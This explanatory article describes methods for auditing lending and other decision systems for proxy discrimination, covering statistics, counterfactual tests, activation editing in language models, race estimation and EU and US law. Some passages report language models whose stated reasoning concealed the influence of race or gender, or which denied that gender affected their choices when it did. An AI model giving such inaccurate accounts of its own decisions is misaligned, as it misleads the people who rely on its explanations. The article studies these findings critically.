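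An auditor should try several kinds of probe before accepting that a characteristic has gone. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests another erasure method with three kinds. For gender in biographies, all three came within about 3 percentage points of the guessing rate. In one dataset labelled by race, where guessing gives 50.1%, a neural network reached only 52.9%, but a method that copies the labels of the nearest neighbours reached 57.3%. In another dataset the neural network did better than the nearest-neighbour method, so an auditor who used only one of them would have missed some of the information that remained.

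### False alarms from testing many variables

Testing many variables multiplies the number of false alarms expected from testing many grounds. Checking each of 192 embedding coordinates against all nine grounds in the UK's Equality Act takes 1,728 tests, and at the 5% level about 86 would give false alarms if no coordinate tracked any ground. Checking combinations of columns takes even more tests, since 40 spending columns form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. This is one reason to train a single probe on all the columns instead.

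Searching for the most revealing region makes the problem worse. Suppose a column lists 1,000 shops with three customers each, and a fifth of all customers belong to the protected group. About eight shops will have only customers from the group by chance. Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the group's share in each region, and excluded birthplaces with fewer than 30 people, including Laos, from the Adult results.

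Hai and Li ran their procedure on random numbers to measure how often it raised false alarms. With 24 tests at a nominal 5% each, at least one false alarm appeared in 83% to 95% of trials. Independent tests with a true 5% rate would give 71%. The excess arose because their tests reused the same data for training and evaluation in rotation, which made chance results vary more than the standard formula assumes. After they corrected for this and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, the figure fell to 3% or less.

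The Bonferroni correction is so strict that it can miss real proxies. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged variables. It uses p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as strong if no link existed. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 / m, and flags that variable and all those before it. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.06 and 0.40, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three variables, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

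Either correction works only if it covers every test the auditor ran. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes by inserting different races and sexes into 98 real sentences, and reports that all 17 significant findings survived the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. That is reassuring if the procedure included the tests that found nothing, because results automatically survive when it is applied only to those with p-values already below 5%.

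A statistically significant link isn't necessarily important, either. With 10,000 customers, a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level, though it would hardly help anyone guess who belongs to the group. An auditor can reduce both problems by using half of the customers to find the variables with the strongest links, then testing only those few on the other half. The correction for multiple tests then has to cover only the final tests, but each uses half as many people, which makes small groups even harder to study.

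## How can it be shown that the variable affected the decision?

A learned variable can reveal a protected characteristic without affecting any decision. Even if the variable is one of a system's inputs, training may give it almost no weight. Weerts and colleagues mention two ordinary reasons. The variable may not help to predict the outcome, or other inputs may predict the outcome better, in which case a training method that penalises complexity tends to drop the variable.

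To show influence, an auditor has to change something and see whether the decisions change.

| Test | What a change in decisions shows | What no change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the variable and keep all other inputs fixed | The system uses the variable | The system ignores it for these people, unless another input has the same effect |
| Give everyone the same value and rerun the system | How much the variable adds to the gap between groups | The gap comes from other inputs |
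| Delete the variable and retrain the system | The other inputs can't fully replace it | The old system ignored it, or the new one rebuilt it |
| Submit paired applications that differ only in signals of group membership | The system reacts to those signals | The system doesn't react to those signals, but may react to others |

### Changing or removing the cluster label

Suppose the lender scores every application and applies a stricter cut-off to the 1,500 customers in the cluster. It refuses the lowest-scoring 30% of them, but would refuse only 10% under the ordinary cut-off. An auditor changes each of their labels to "outside the cluster", changes nothing else and runs the applications again. Refusals among these customers fall from 450 to 150, so the label caused 300 refusals, 240 of them in the protected group. The refusal rate is now 10% in both groups, so the gap has disappeared. The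 auditor can also name the 300 people, which helps them if they bring claims. A court would still have to decide whether the label's influence was significant enough in law.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because another input can have the same effect. Suppose the lender applies the stricter cut-off to anyone who is in the cluster or sent money abroad more than ten times last year. If a customer meets both conditions, changing only the cluster label or only the number of transfers makes no difference, so the auditor would have to change both.

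When the input is text, researchers can delete the information about the variable and rerun the system to see whether its decision changes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two language models' decisions with and without data on race and gender. The average shift was 1.34 logits (units of log odds) for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Shifts of that size would raise a 50% probability of a "yes" to 79% and 98%, respectively.

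That average ignores the direction of each shift, so a model whose answers changed erratically with any rewording would also score high. The researchers therefore checked whether race and gender helped predict a model's answer when its answer without them was known. They did for both models, so the answers systematically favoured some groups.

### When the changed person could not exist

Changing one input can produce a person who could not exist. If an auditor changes the sex of a man who graduated from the former boys' school before it admitted girls, the record describes a woman who graduated from a school that didn't yet admit girls. Similarly, if the auditor changes only the cluster label, a customer whose spending is close to the cluster's centre can be labelled "outside the cluster", which k-means would never do. This mismatch doesn't matter if the lender's policy uses only the label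 and the score. But if a default model uses the label together with the spending columns, its training data contained no such combination, and its output may be arbitrary.

The problem is worse for complex proxies. To test whether a system uses skin colour in photographs, an auditor would need pairs of photographs that differ only in skin colour. Weerts and colleagues explain that a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a prediction, can't replace such pairs because it may highlight a person's face without showing whether the system responds to skin colour or another feature.

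In a more realistic test of the lender's system, the auditor changes part of a customer's raw record, such as their transfers abroad, and lets the clustering step assign a new label. The auditor also has to decide what else in the record would change, since a customer who sent no money abroad might have spent it at home.

Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives great weight to programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. If the auditor changes only the subject, the score barely changes. If the auditor also adds the programming experience that computer science students usually gain, the score changes a lot. The first test shows whether the model uses the subject directly. The second shows whether the subject affects the score overall, including through experience, but the auditor has to defend assumptions about how the subject affects experience.

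### Retraining can rebuild the variable

The firm could also delete the variable and train the system again. A loan example in Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, shows why this can fail. Suppose loan officers have set interest rates by this rule:

rate = base − salary − z

Here z is 1 for white applicants and −1 for everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. Salary is a score unrelated to race. A neighbourhood score has a correlation of r with z and played no part in the officers' decisions. All the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the lender deletes z and trains a linear model on the old rates, the model learns:

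rate = base − salary − r × neighbourhood

The neighbourhood score now partly replaces race in the decision. The original gap between the groups was 2 points. The average neighbourhood score is r for white applicants and −r for the others, so the new gap is 2r². With r = 0.5, a quarter of the original gap remains, and with r = 0.9, 81% does. The same formula works for many columns if r is the correlation between z and their best combination. In the shop example, 100 weak hints had a combined correlation of 0.71, which would preserve half of the gap.

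A cluster label is even easier to rebuild, because k-means computed it from columns that the lender still has. So even if the gap is the same after retraining without the label, the old system may have relied heavily on it. A change in the gap can also be misleading, because two training runs rarely produce exactly the same model. An auditor should retrain several times with the variable and several times without it.

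Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, proposed a way to detect rebuilding. The auditor trains one model with the protected characteristic and one without it, then compares how they rank two people from the same group. Suppose r is 0.5 and two non-white applicants have these scores:

| | Salary | Neighbourhood | Rate with race in the model | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
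| Applicant 1 | 0.2 | −1 | base + 0.8 | base + 0.3 |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 1 | base + 1.0 | base − 0.5 |

The model that includes race gives Applicant 1 the lower rate because Applicant 1 has the higher salary. The model without race reverses the order, although both applicants belong to the same group. Ghili and colleagues treat such a reversal as a sign that another feature has become a proxy. They propose including the protected characteristic during training and then giving everyone the same value for it when the model makes decisions. In this example, the rule would become base − salary. The lender would need data on race to do this.

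Researchers can also change the training data instead of deleting a variable. Partway through a language model's training, *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it then shrank in models of two sizes, which is evidence that the original documents had contributed to the bias.

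### Paired applications

Researchers have long tested human employers with pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran a similar test on 29 language models across 177 occupations, using candidate profiles that stated sex, race and disability. Models that had completed their training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

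Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Before that stage, when the models had only learned to predict text, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about a fifth as large. This suggests that the influence on decisions came mostly from the final stage rather than from self-supervised text prediction. But before the final stage the models hardly responded to qualifications either, so they may have been poor at choosing candidates at all.

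A paired test can miss a proxy. If an auditor sends the lender two applications with different names but the same spending record, k-means puts both in the same cluster and the lender treats them alike. The auditor finds no difference, although the cluster produces an 11-point gap. The test could detect the proxy only if the applications also differed in spending, and the lender could then object that they differ in more than ethnicity.

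Asking the system whether it considered a characteristic cannot replace these tests. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found that swapping the genders of the people in a scenario frequently changed some models' decisions, even though those models reported that gender had no influence.

### Looking for a proxy inside a program

An auditor may not know which variable to test, because a model can compute a proxy as an intermediate step. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that takes a program apart and tests each intermediate calculation. It reports those that are associated with the protected characteristic and also influence the output. People then decide whether each reported use is acceptable.

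One of their examples is a bank that hides its use of race. Suppose its applicants are spread evenly over four ZIP codes. Everyone in w1 and w2 is white, everyone in b1 and b2 is Black, and half the people in each ZIP code are keen to borrow. The bank uses this decision tree:

- If the ZIP code is w1 or w2, offer a loan only to applicants who are keen.
- Otherwise, offer a loan only to applicants who are not keen.

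The bank makes offers to half of each group, so comparing offer rates shows no difference. But among applicants who are keen on a loan, every white applicant gets an offer and no Black applicant does.

The algorithm measures the association between a calculation X and the characteristic Z as:

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure of association is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, the algorithm replaces the variable's value with its value for a randomly chosen applicant and records how often the decision changes.

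| Calculation | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ZIP code w1 or w2? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is the applicant keen? | 0 | 0.5 |

The algorithm would report the ZIP code question. It would not report a tree that tested whether the ZIP code was either w1 or b1, because the result would be unrelated to race, even though the bank could still have worked out each applicant's race from the full ZIP code.

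The lender's cluster has an association of 0.21 with the protected group and an influence of only 0.05, because replacing a customer's label with a random one usually leaves it unchanged. An auditor who set high thresholds for these measures would miss this cluster, even though it accounts for the lender's whole gap.

Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult census data after deleting sex. The tree split first on the person's relationship to the householder, which often reveals sex, and their detection algorithm flagged this split. In data on 125 Japanese credit applicants, joblessness had an association of 0.020 with sex, while the model's final decision had an association of 0.005 with sex. They noted that a bank might be able to justify using joblessness.

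The method requires access to the program itself. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four basic requirements for a test of proxy use, because the effects of a proxy can cancel out in the output. Their algorithm can miss a proxy made up of many different calculations that each have weak influence, and a firm could rewrite its program to avoid detection. They left deep neural networks to future work. A large network performs billions of small calculations, few of which mean anything on their own.

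Researchers who study neural networks still look for both association and influence, but they examine directions or features in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) instead of parts of a program.

### Editing race and gender inside language models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. The résumés differed only in signals of race or gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When the prompts also described a real company or limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

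Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They first gave each model a separate set of artificial descriptions and calculated its average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. If v is the activation for a new résumé, v·u is its position along that direction. The edit moves it to the midpoint b between the two groups:

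v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if the groups' average positions are 3 and −1, then b is 1. Résumés at 2.5 and −0.5 both move to 1, while their components at right angles to u stay the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change in every layer and for every piece of text. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

The edit also worked when no name revealed the applicant's race. The models favoured anonymous résumés that mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. Editing the direction reduced this gap, even though the direction came from a different dataset that had nothing to do with these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges, which can also signal prestige or region.

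The models' written reasoning did not show that the demographic signal affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when that signal changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

An edit can damage a model. When Karvonen and Marks set the positions to zero instead of the midpoint, Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Even with the midpoint, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An auditor should check for such losses before attributing a smaller gap to race alone.

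Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models on invented applications for jobs and university places. They searched for a set of directions along which copying one applicant's values to another had the same effect as swapping their names. Copying the values and swapping the names led to the same decision in 74% to 85% of cases. Giving all applicants the average values along these directions reduced the bias of Google's Gemma 2B by 37% to 57%. They also found that an edit may not carry over to a new task.

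The directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but sometimes failed when the researchers changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race. So if an edit does not reduce a gap, the model may still be using race but representing it in another way. The edit for Gemma covered 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in the model's activations, so it may have removed more than information about race. Gemma 2B also had a different bias, favouring white and Asian applicants.

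### What does one internal unit stand for?

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared features that track a group with features that affect the output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions with races and genders, ranked its features by both criteria, and switched off the top 100 in each layer.

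Switching off the features that most affected a model's guesses of race from names reduced its racial stereotyping of professions by 34% and its accuracy with names by 2.1%. Switching off the features that correlated most with race in the profession task reduced that accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced the stereotyping. Correlated features were the better ones to switch off in a task about the education that each job requires. Switching them off reduced bias by 31%, while switching off the most influential features increased it by 75.5%. These were word-matching tasks, so the figures don't show what would happen to decisions about real applicants.

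The most influential features responded mainly to formal, technical or academic language rather than to mentions of race or gender, so an auditor who searched for features labelled "race" would have missed them.

Researchers also disagree about how much can be learned from a single neuron. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, stress that many neurons respond to several concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's behaviour can be traced through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. These findings are compatible, because a few neurons can account for a decision even if each responds to several concepts.

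A name such as "the race neuron" is a hypothesis about all the inputs that activate a unit. An auditor can more safely report what the experiment measured, for example that editing the unit reduced the gap in interview rates from 11 points to 1.

### How controlling for a variable can hide a disparity

Outsiders often can't run experiments and have only records of past decisions. They commonly use regression to compare people who are alike in every recorded respect except group membership. If they also control for the lender's cluster, they introduce included-variable bias and miss the 11-point gap.

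*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) to show how controlling for a variable can hide its discriminatory effect. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling could have concluded that race made no difference, because the comparison would have removed the effect of the diploma requirement.

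Leaving out every variable isn't the answer, since some differences between applicants may justify different decisions. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps:

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, R, such as the probability of default.
2. Fit the equation "probability of refusal = a + d × group + b × R", where group is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The value of d is the gap between people with the same estimated risk.
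3. Calculate how much d could change if the risk estimates were wrong by a given amount.

A variable can then explain a disparity only as far as it helps to predict risk. The two worlds described earlier, in which the lender's cluster reflected either grocery shopping or past arrears, illustrate the difference. Suppose that only arrears predict default, and that the two groups have equal rates of arrears inside the cluster and equal rates outside it. Suppose also that the lender's application score ignores arrears.

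| Gap in refusal rates, in percentage points | Spending habits | Past arrears |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Controlling for the cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusting for risk | 11.25 | 8.6 |

In the arrears world, 38% of the protected group have been in arrears, compared with 7% of everyone else, and this difference explains 2.6 points of the gap. The other 8.6 points arise because the lender uses the cluster instead of arrears. This makes the lender stricter with people in the cluster who were never in arrears and more lenient with people outside the cluster who were.

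The method measures the part of a gap that risk does not explain, but it does not identify which variable caused that part. To attribute the 8.6 points to the cluster, an auditor would still have to change or remove the label.

### 2.2 million police stops

Jung and colleagues applied their method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they stop, patting down their outer clothing, if they suspect the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Only 1.7% of frisks found a weapon.

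The researchers trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict whether a person had a weapon, then used it to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011.

| Method | How much more often officers frisked Black and Hispanic people than white people |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| Controlling for everything recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
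| Adjusting for estimated risk | about 15 points |

The standard regression removed most of the racial gap in frisk rates because it controlled for notes such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but only weakly predicted weapons. The risk-adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon, yet officers frisked them less often.

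A single number can still hide differences within groups. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low estimated risk, but less often at high estimated risk. Jung and colleagues point out that the law has not settled how to treat such a case.

The main objection is that the estimated risk may be wrong or biased. The model had to learn from the people officers frisked, because nobody knows whether the others had weapons. If officers frisked white people only when they saw something suspicious that the forms did not record, the model would overestimate the risk for white people they did not frisk, and the adjusted gap would be too large.

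To see how large such errors might be, the researchers deleted two ten-item sections of the stop form and estimated everyone's risk again. The estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or 44% of the rate at which frisks found weapons. With errors of that size, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points for both groups. But deleting recorded information only suggests how much unrecorded information might matter.

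The outcome can be biased too. A weapon is either there or not, but "confirmed fraud" also depends on whom a bank checks. As in the earlier example, a group the bank checks more often will seem riskier than it is, and adjusting for this apparent risk will make the extra checks look justified.

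## What can be done when nobody recorded the protected characteristic?

The New York police study was possible because officers had recorded the race of the people they stopped. A lender usually has no record of its customers' race, partly because the law restricts who may collect this information and for what purpose.

### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that these categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. A European lender can therefore use the dates of birth it already has to test its clusters for age discrimination, but it cannot test them for ethnic discrimination without an exception.

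One exception is explicit consent, so the lender could ask its customers for their ethnicity. However, those who answer may differ from those who don't, and someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse.

The EU AI Act created another exception for detecting and correcting bias. Article 10(5) originally limited it to providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers AI systems that are not high-risk and deployers, the organisations that use a system. The lender could rely on it whether it built or bought its clustering, as long as the clustering counts as an AI system or model.

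The processing must be strictly necessary, and the firm must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the firm documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
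- The firm records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

A lender could cite Zaccour and colleagues on the first condition, since they found that synthetic data consistently hid disparities. The ban on access by other parties is a bigger obstacle for outside auditors, because this exception lets the lender test itself but not pass its customers' ethnicity to a researcher or a claimant's expert.

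Article 4a permits testing for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review, and the final text kept the requirement of strict necessity.

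A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself, but it is not yet law. Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

### What US lending rules allow

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars US lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), an FDIC manual for bank examiners, lists the exceptions. Lenders may ask when the law requires the data for monitoring, or to test themselves.

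The monitoring exception matters most for home loans. According to the CFPB (2017), the federal consumer finance regulator, lenders must collect this information for certain loans secured by a dwelling, so researchers can count mortgage refusals by race. For other consumer loans, the Federal Reserve Board kept the ban in 2003 and added the exception for self-tests (*Equal Credit Opportunity*). Lenders to small businesses will have to comply with a separate data collection rule from January 2028, according to the CFPB.

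Lenders now have less reason to test themselves. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact to enforce the Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn it (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), and civil rights and community groups filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis.

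### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Sharma reports that lenders usually estimate race instead of observing it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census data on the racial makeup of people with each common surname and of each neighbourhood.

The table works through one applicant, a Mr Robinson, with invented figures.

| | Black | White | Other |
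|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of people with this surname | 44% | 49% | 7% |
| 2. Residents of the neighbourhood | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| 3. People in the whole country | 40 million | 200 million | 90 million |
| 4. Row 2 divided by row 3, per million | 15.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5. Row 1 times row 4 | 6.60 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 6. Row 5 divided by its total, 7.42 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Row 4 gives the chance that a random member of each group lives in this neighbourhood. The final estimate of 89% is higher than the estimate from the surname alone (44%) or the neighbourhood alone (60%). Only 12% of people in the country are Black, so the surname and the neighbourhood each make it much more likely that this person is Black.

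If Mr Robinson lived in a neighbourhood with 50 Black, 900 white and 50 other residents, the same calculation would give 20%. If he is Black, an auditor who labels everyone above 50% as Black would label him correctly in the first neighbourhood and wrongly in the second. The method therefore works best where neighbourhoods are segregated and tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas.

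BISG also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is false if families with the same name live close together. It can't estimate religion, disability or sexual orientation, and it needs detailed tables that many countries don't publish. In the EU, using it probably still falls under Article 9, because the article covers data *revealing* ethnic origin and BISG is meant to produce such data.

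### How wrong labels shrink the gap

Suppose the lender's auditor has estimated labels that identify 80% of the protected group (the sensitivity) and correctly exclude 95% of everyone else (the specificity). Suppose also that, within each group, the labelling errors are unrelated to refusals.

| | Labelled as members | Labelled as others |
|---|---|---|
| Real members | 1,600, of whom 352 refused | 400, of whom 88 refused |
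| Everyone else | 400, of whom 43 refused | 7,600, of whom 817 refused |
| Total | 395 of 2,000 refused (19.75%) | 905 of 8,000 refused (11.3%) |

The measured gap is about 8.4 percentage points instead of 11.25, because each labelled set contains some people from the other group. Let a be the share of real members among people labelled as members (here 80%) and b their share among people labelled as others (here 5%). The first set's refusal rate is 10.75 + 11.25a and the second's is 10.75 + 11.25b, so:

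measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

Here a − b is 0.75. An auditor who knows a and b can divide the measured gap by 0.75 to recover the true one. Dividing also magnifies chance variation by the same factor, so it doesn't restore the lost precision. The auditor needs about 285 people with each label instead of 166, by the standard sample-size formula.

The same labels are much worse for a small group. If the protected group made up 2% of the 10,000 customers, the labels would identify 160 of its 200 members but also mislabel 490 other people. Only a quarter of the people labelled as members would belong to the group, and a true gap of 11.25 points would appear to be only 2.7. Estimated labels weaken tests of proxy capacity in the same way, so Sharma suggests lowering the threshold when the labels are estimated.

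### When the errors depend on the decision

The correction fails if the labels miss some members of the protected group more often than others, and the members they miss more often are refused at a different rate from the rest. This is likely with BISG. For example, if the lender's cluster reflects shops in neighbourhoods where the protected group is concentrated, BISG will identify most group members inside the cluster and miss many outside it.

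In each row of the next table, the labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% overall.

| Members recognised inside the cluster | Members recognised outside it | Measured gap | Gap after dividing by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8.4 points | 11.25 points |
| 95% | 57.5% | 10.7 points | 14.25 points |
| 70% | 95% | 6.9 points | 9.25 points |

The true gap is 11.25 points in every row. An auditor who knew only the overall error rates could not tell which row applied, and would overstate the gap in the second row and understate it in the third.

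A related mistake can arise when the auditor measures whether a cluster is correlated with ethnicity. If k-means used customers' home coordinates and the auditor estimated ethnicity from their addresses, some of the correlation between cluster and estimated ethnicity would come from using location twice. The auditor could check this by estimating ethnicity from names alone, though those estimates would contain more errors.

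### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An auditor who doesn't know how the errors relate to refusals can calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. Suppose the auditor knows the refusals for each label, and knows that 1,600 of the people labelled as members and 400 of those labelled as others really belong to the group.

At one extreme, none of the 1,300 refused customers belongs to the group, which is possible because each labelled set contains enough people from outside the group to account for all its refusals. At the other extreme, all 395 refused customers labelled as members belong to it, and so do 400 of the 905 refused customers labelled as others. The group's refusals could therefore range from 0 to 795. The gap could be anywhere from −16 to +33 percentage points, so we couldn't tell which group was worse off.

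The auditor can narrow the range by adding an assumption that others can examine. For example, the auditor might assume that, among people with the same label, the lender refuses real members one to three times as often as others. The gap is then between 6.3 and 14.3 points. To dispute the assumption, the lender would have to argue that it refuses members less often than non-members with the same label.

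The auditor could narrow the range more convincingly by asking a few hundred customers, including both accepted and refused customers, for their ethnicity. If enough people in both groups replied, the answers would show whether the labels were wrong more often for refused customers.

### Searching for disadvantaged groups without labels

Unsupervised learning can also help find discrimination. An auditor can use it to look for any set of similar people with a high refusal rate, then investigate who they are, instead of starting with a protected group and measuring its refusal rate.

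Holstege and colleagues used an algorithm called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had developed for recommender systems. The auditor needs people's characteristics, the system's decisions and a measure of disadvantage, such as the refusal rate. The search has these steps:

1. Set aside some of the people for a later test, and put the rest in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the measure varies most. For refusals, that is the cluster with a refusal rate closest to 50%.
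3. Split it into two by people's characteristics, with k-means for numbers or a similar method, k-modes, for categories.
4. Keep the split if both parts reach a minimum size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no further split is possible or the search reaches a set number of rounds.
6. Assign the people set aside to the nearest cluster centre, and test whether each cluster's rate differs from everyone else's.

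The published algorithm also requires one of the two parts to have at least as high a rate as the cluster had before the split. Every split meets this requirement, since the two parts can't both be below their combined average, so only the minimum size can block a split.

In simulations, Holstege and colleagues found that testing the clusters on separate people and applying the Bonferroni correction together kept the tool from reporting differences that did not exist.

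The search might find the cluster again in the lender's spending records and show that the lender refuses 30% of the customers in it and 10% of the others. It would describe how the customers in the cluster spend, but not reveal that 80% of them belong to a protected group. It would also flag the cluster in the same way whether the cluster reflected past arrears or grocery shopping.

### The audit of Dutch student grants

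Holstege and colleagues tested the unsupervised auditing tool on a known case of discrimination. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to decide which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The algorithm used type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. People wrote its rules by hand, so it contained no learned variable.

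The agency's algorithm gave points for age and distance from the parents' address, added extra points in some cases where its age records differed, and multiplied the total by a factor for education. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Without the extra points, an 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived 1 to 2 kilometres from the parents' address scored 95 × 1.2 = 114. A university student of the same age scored 95 × 0.8 = 76 at that distance, and 35 × 0.8 = 28 at 20 to 50 kilometres.

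The agency scored more than 350,000 students. It did not use migration background as an input, but it disproportionately checked students with a non-European background. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

The researchers applied the search to 214,599 students from 2014, using high-risk classification as the measure of disadvantage. They held back 20% of the students for the test. The search found three clusters.

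| Cluster | Students | Classified as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only university students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: more students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from official statistics, which the search did not use. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European background for combinations of education, age and distance. There are 160 possible combinations. All students with the same combination fall into the same cluster, so the researchers could average the shares within each cluster without knowing any individual's background.

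If students within each cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score whatever their background, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that about 28% of those with a non-European background would have been classified as high risk, compared with 18% of the rest. We can't tell from the published averages whether this assumption holds.

The search gave similar results for 2019, when it found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were classified as high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

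The test was easier than most real searches would be. The researchers clustered students by the same three characteristics that the algorithm used to score them, so large differences between clusters were almost certain. They also knew beforehand which group had suffered discrimination. An auditor of a system with hundreds of inputs, or with access to only some of them, might not find such clear differences. The search also can't isolate a group smaller than its minimum cluster size. The researchers tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 in the 2014 data.

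Without the official statistics, an auditor would have learned only that the algorithm flagged many vocational students who lived near their parents. Those students are not a protected group in law. Somebody had to suspect a link with migration background and find data to test it, although 59% of the students in the third cluster did not have a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool can't establish prohibited discrimination and should serve as a starting point for human experts. The auditor has to compare the cluster with each ground that might explain it, and may find that none does.

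### Statistics from a trusted third party

The Dutch agency never had to hold its students' migration background, because a statistics office that already had the data did the matching. The lender could try the same approach by sending the office each customer's identity, cluster label and loan decision. The office would return how many people were refused and accepted in each group, inside and outside the cluster. Those eight counts are enough to calculate the 11.25-point gap and show that the cluster accounts for all of it.

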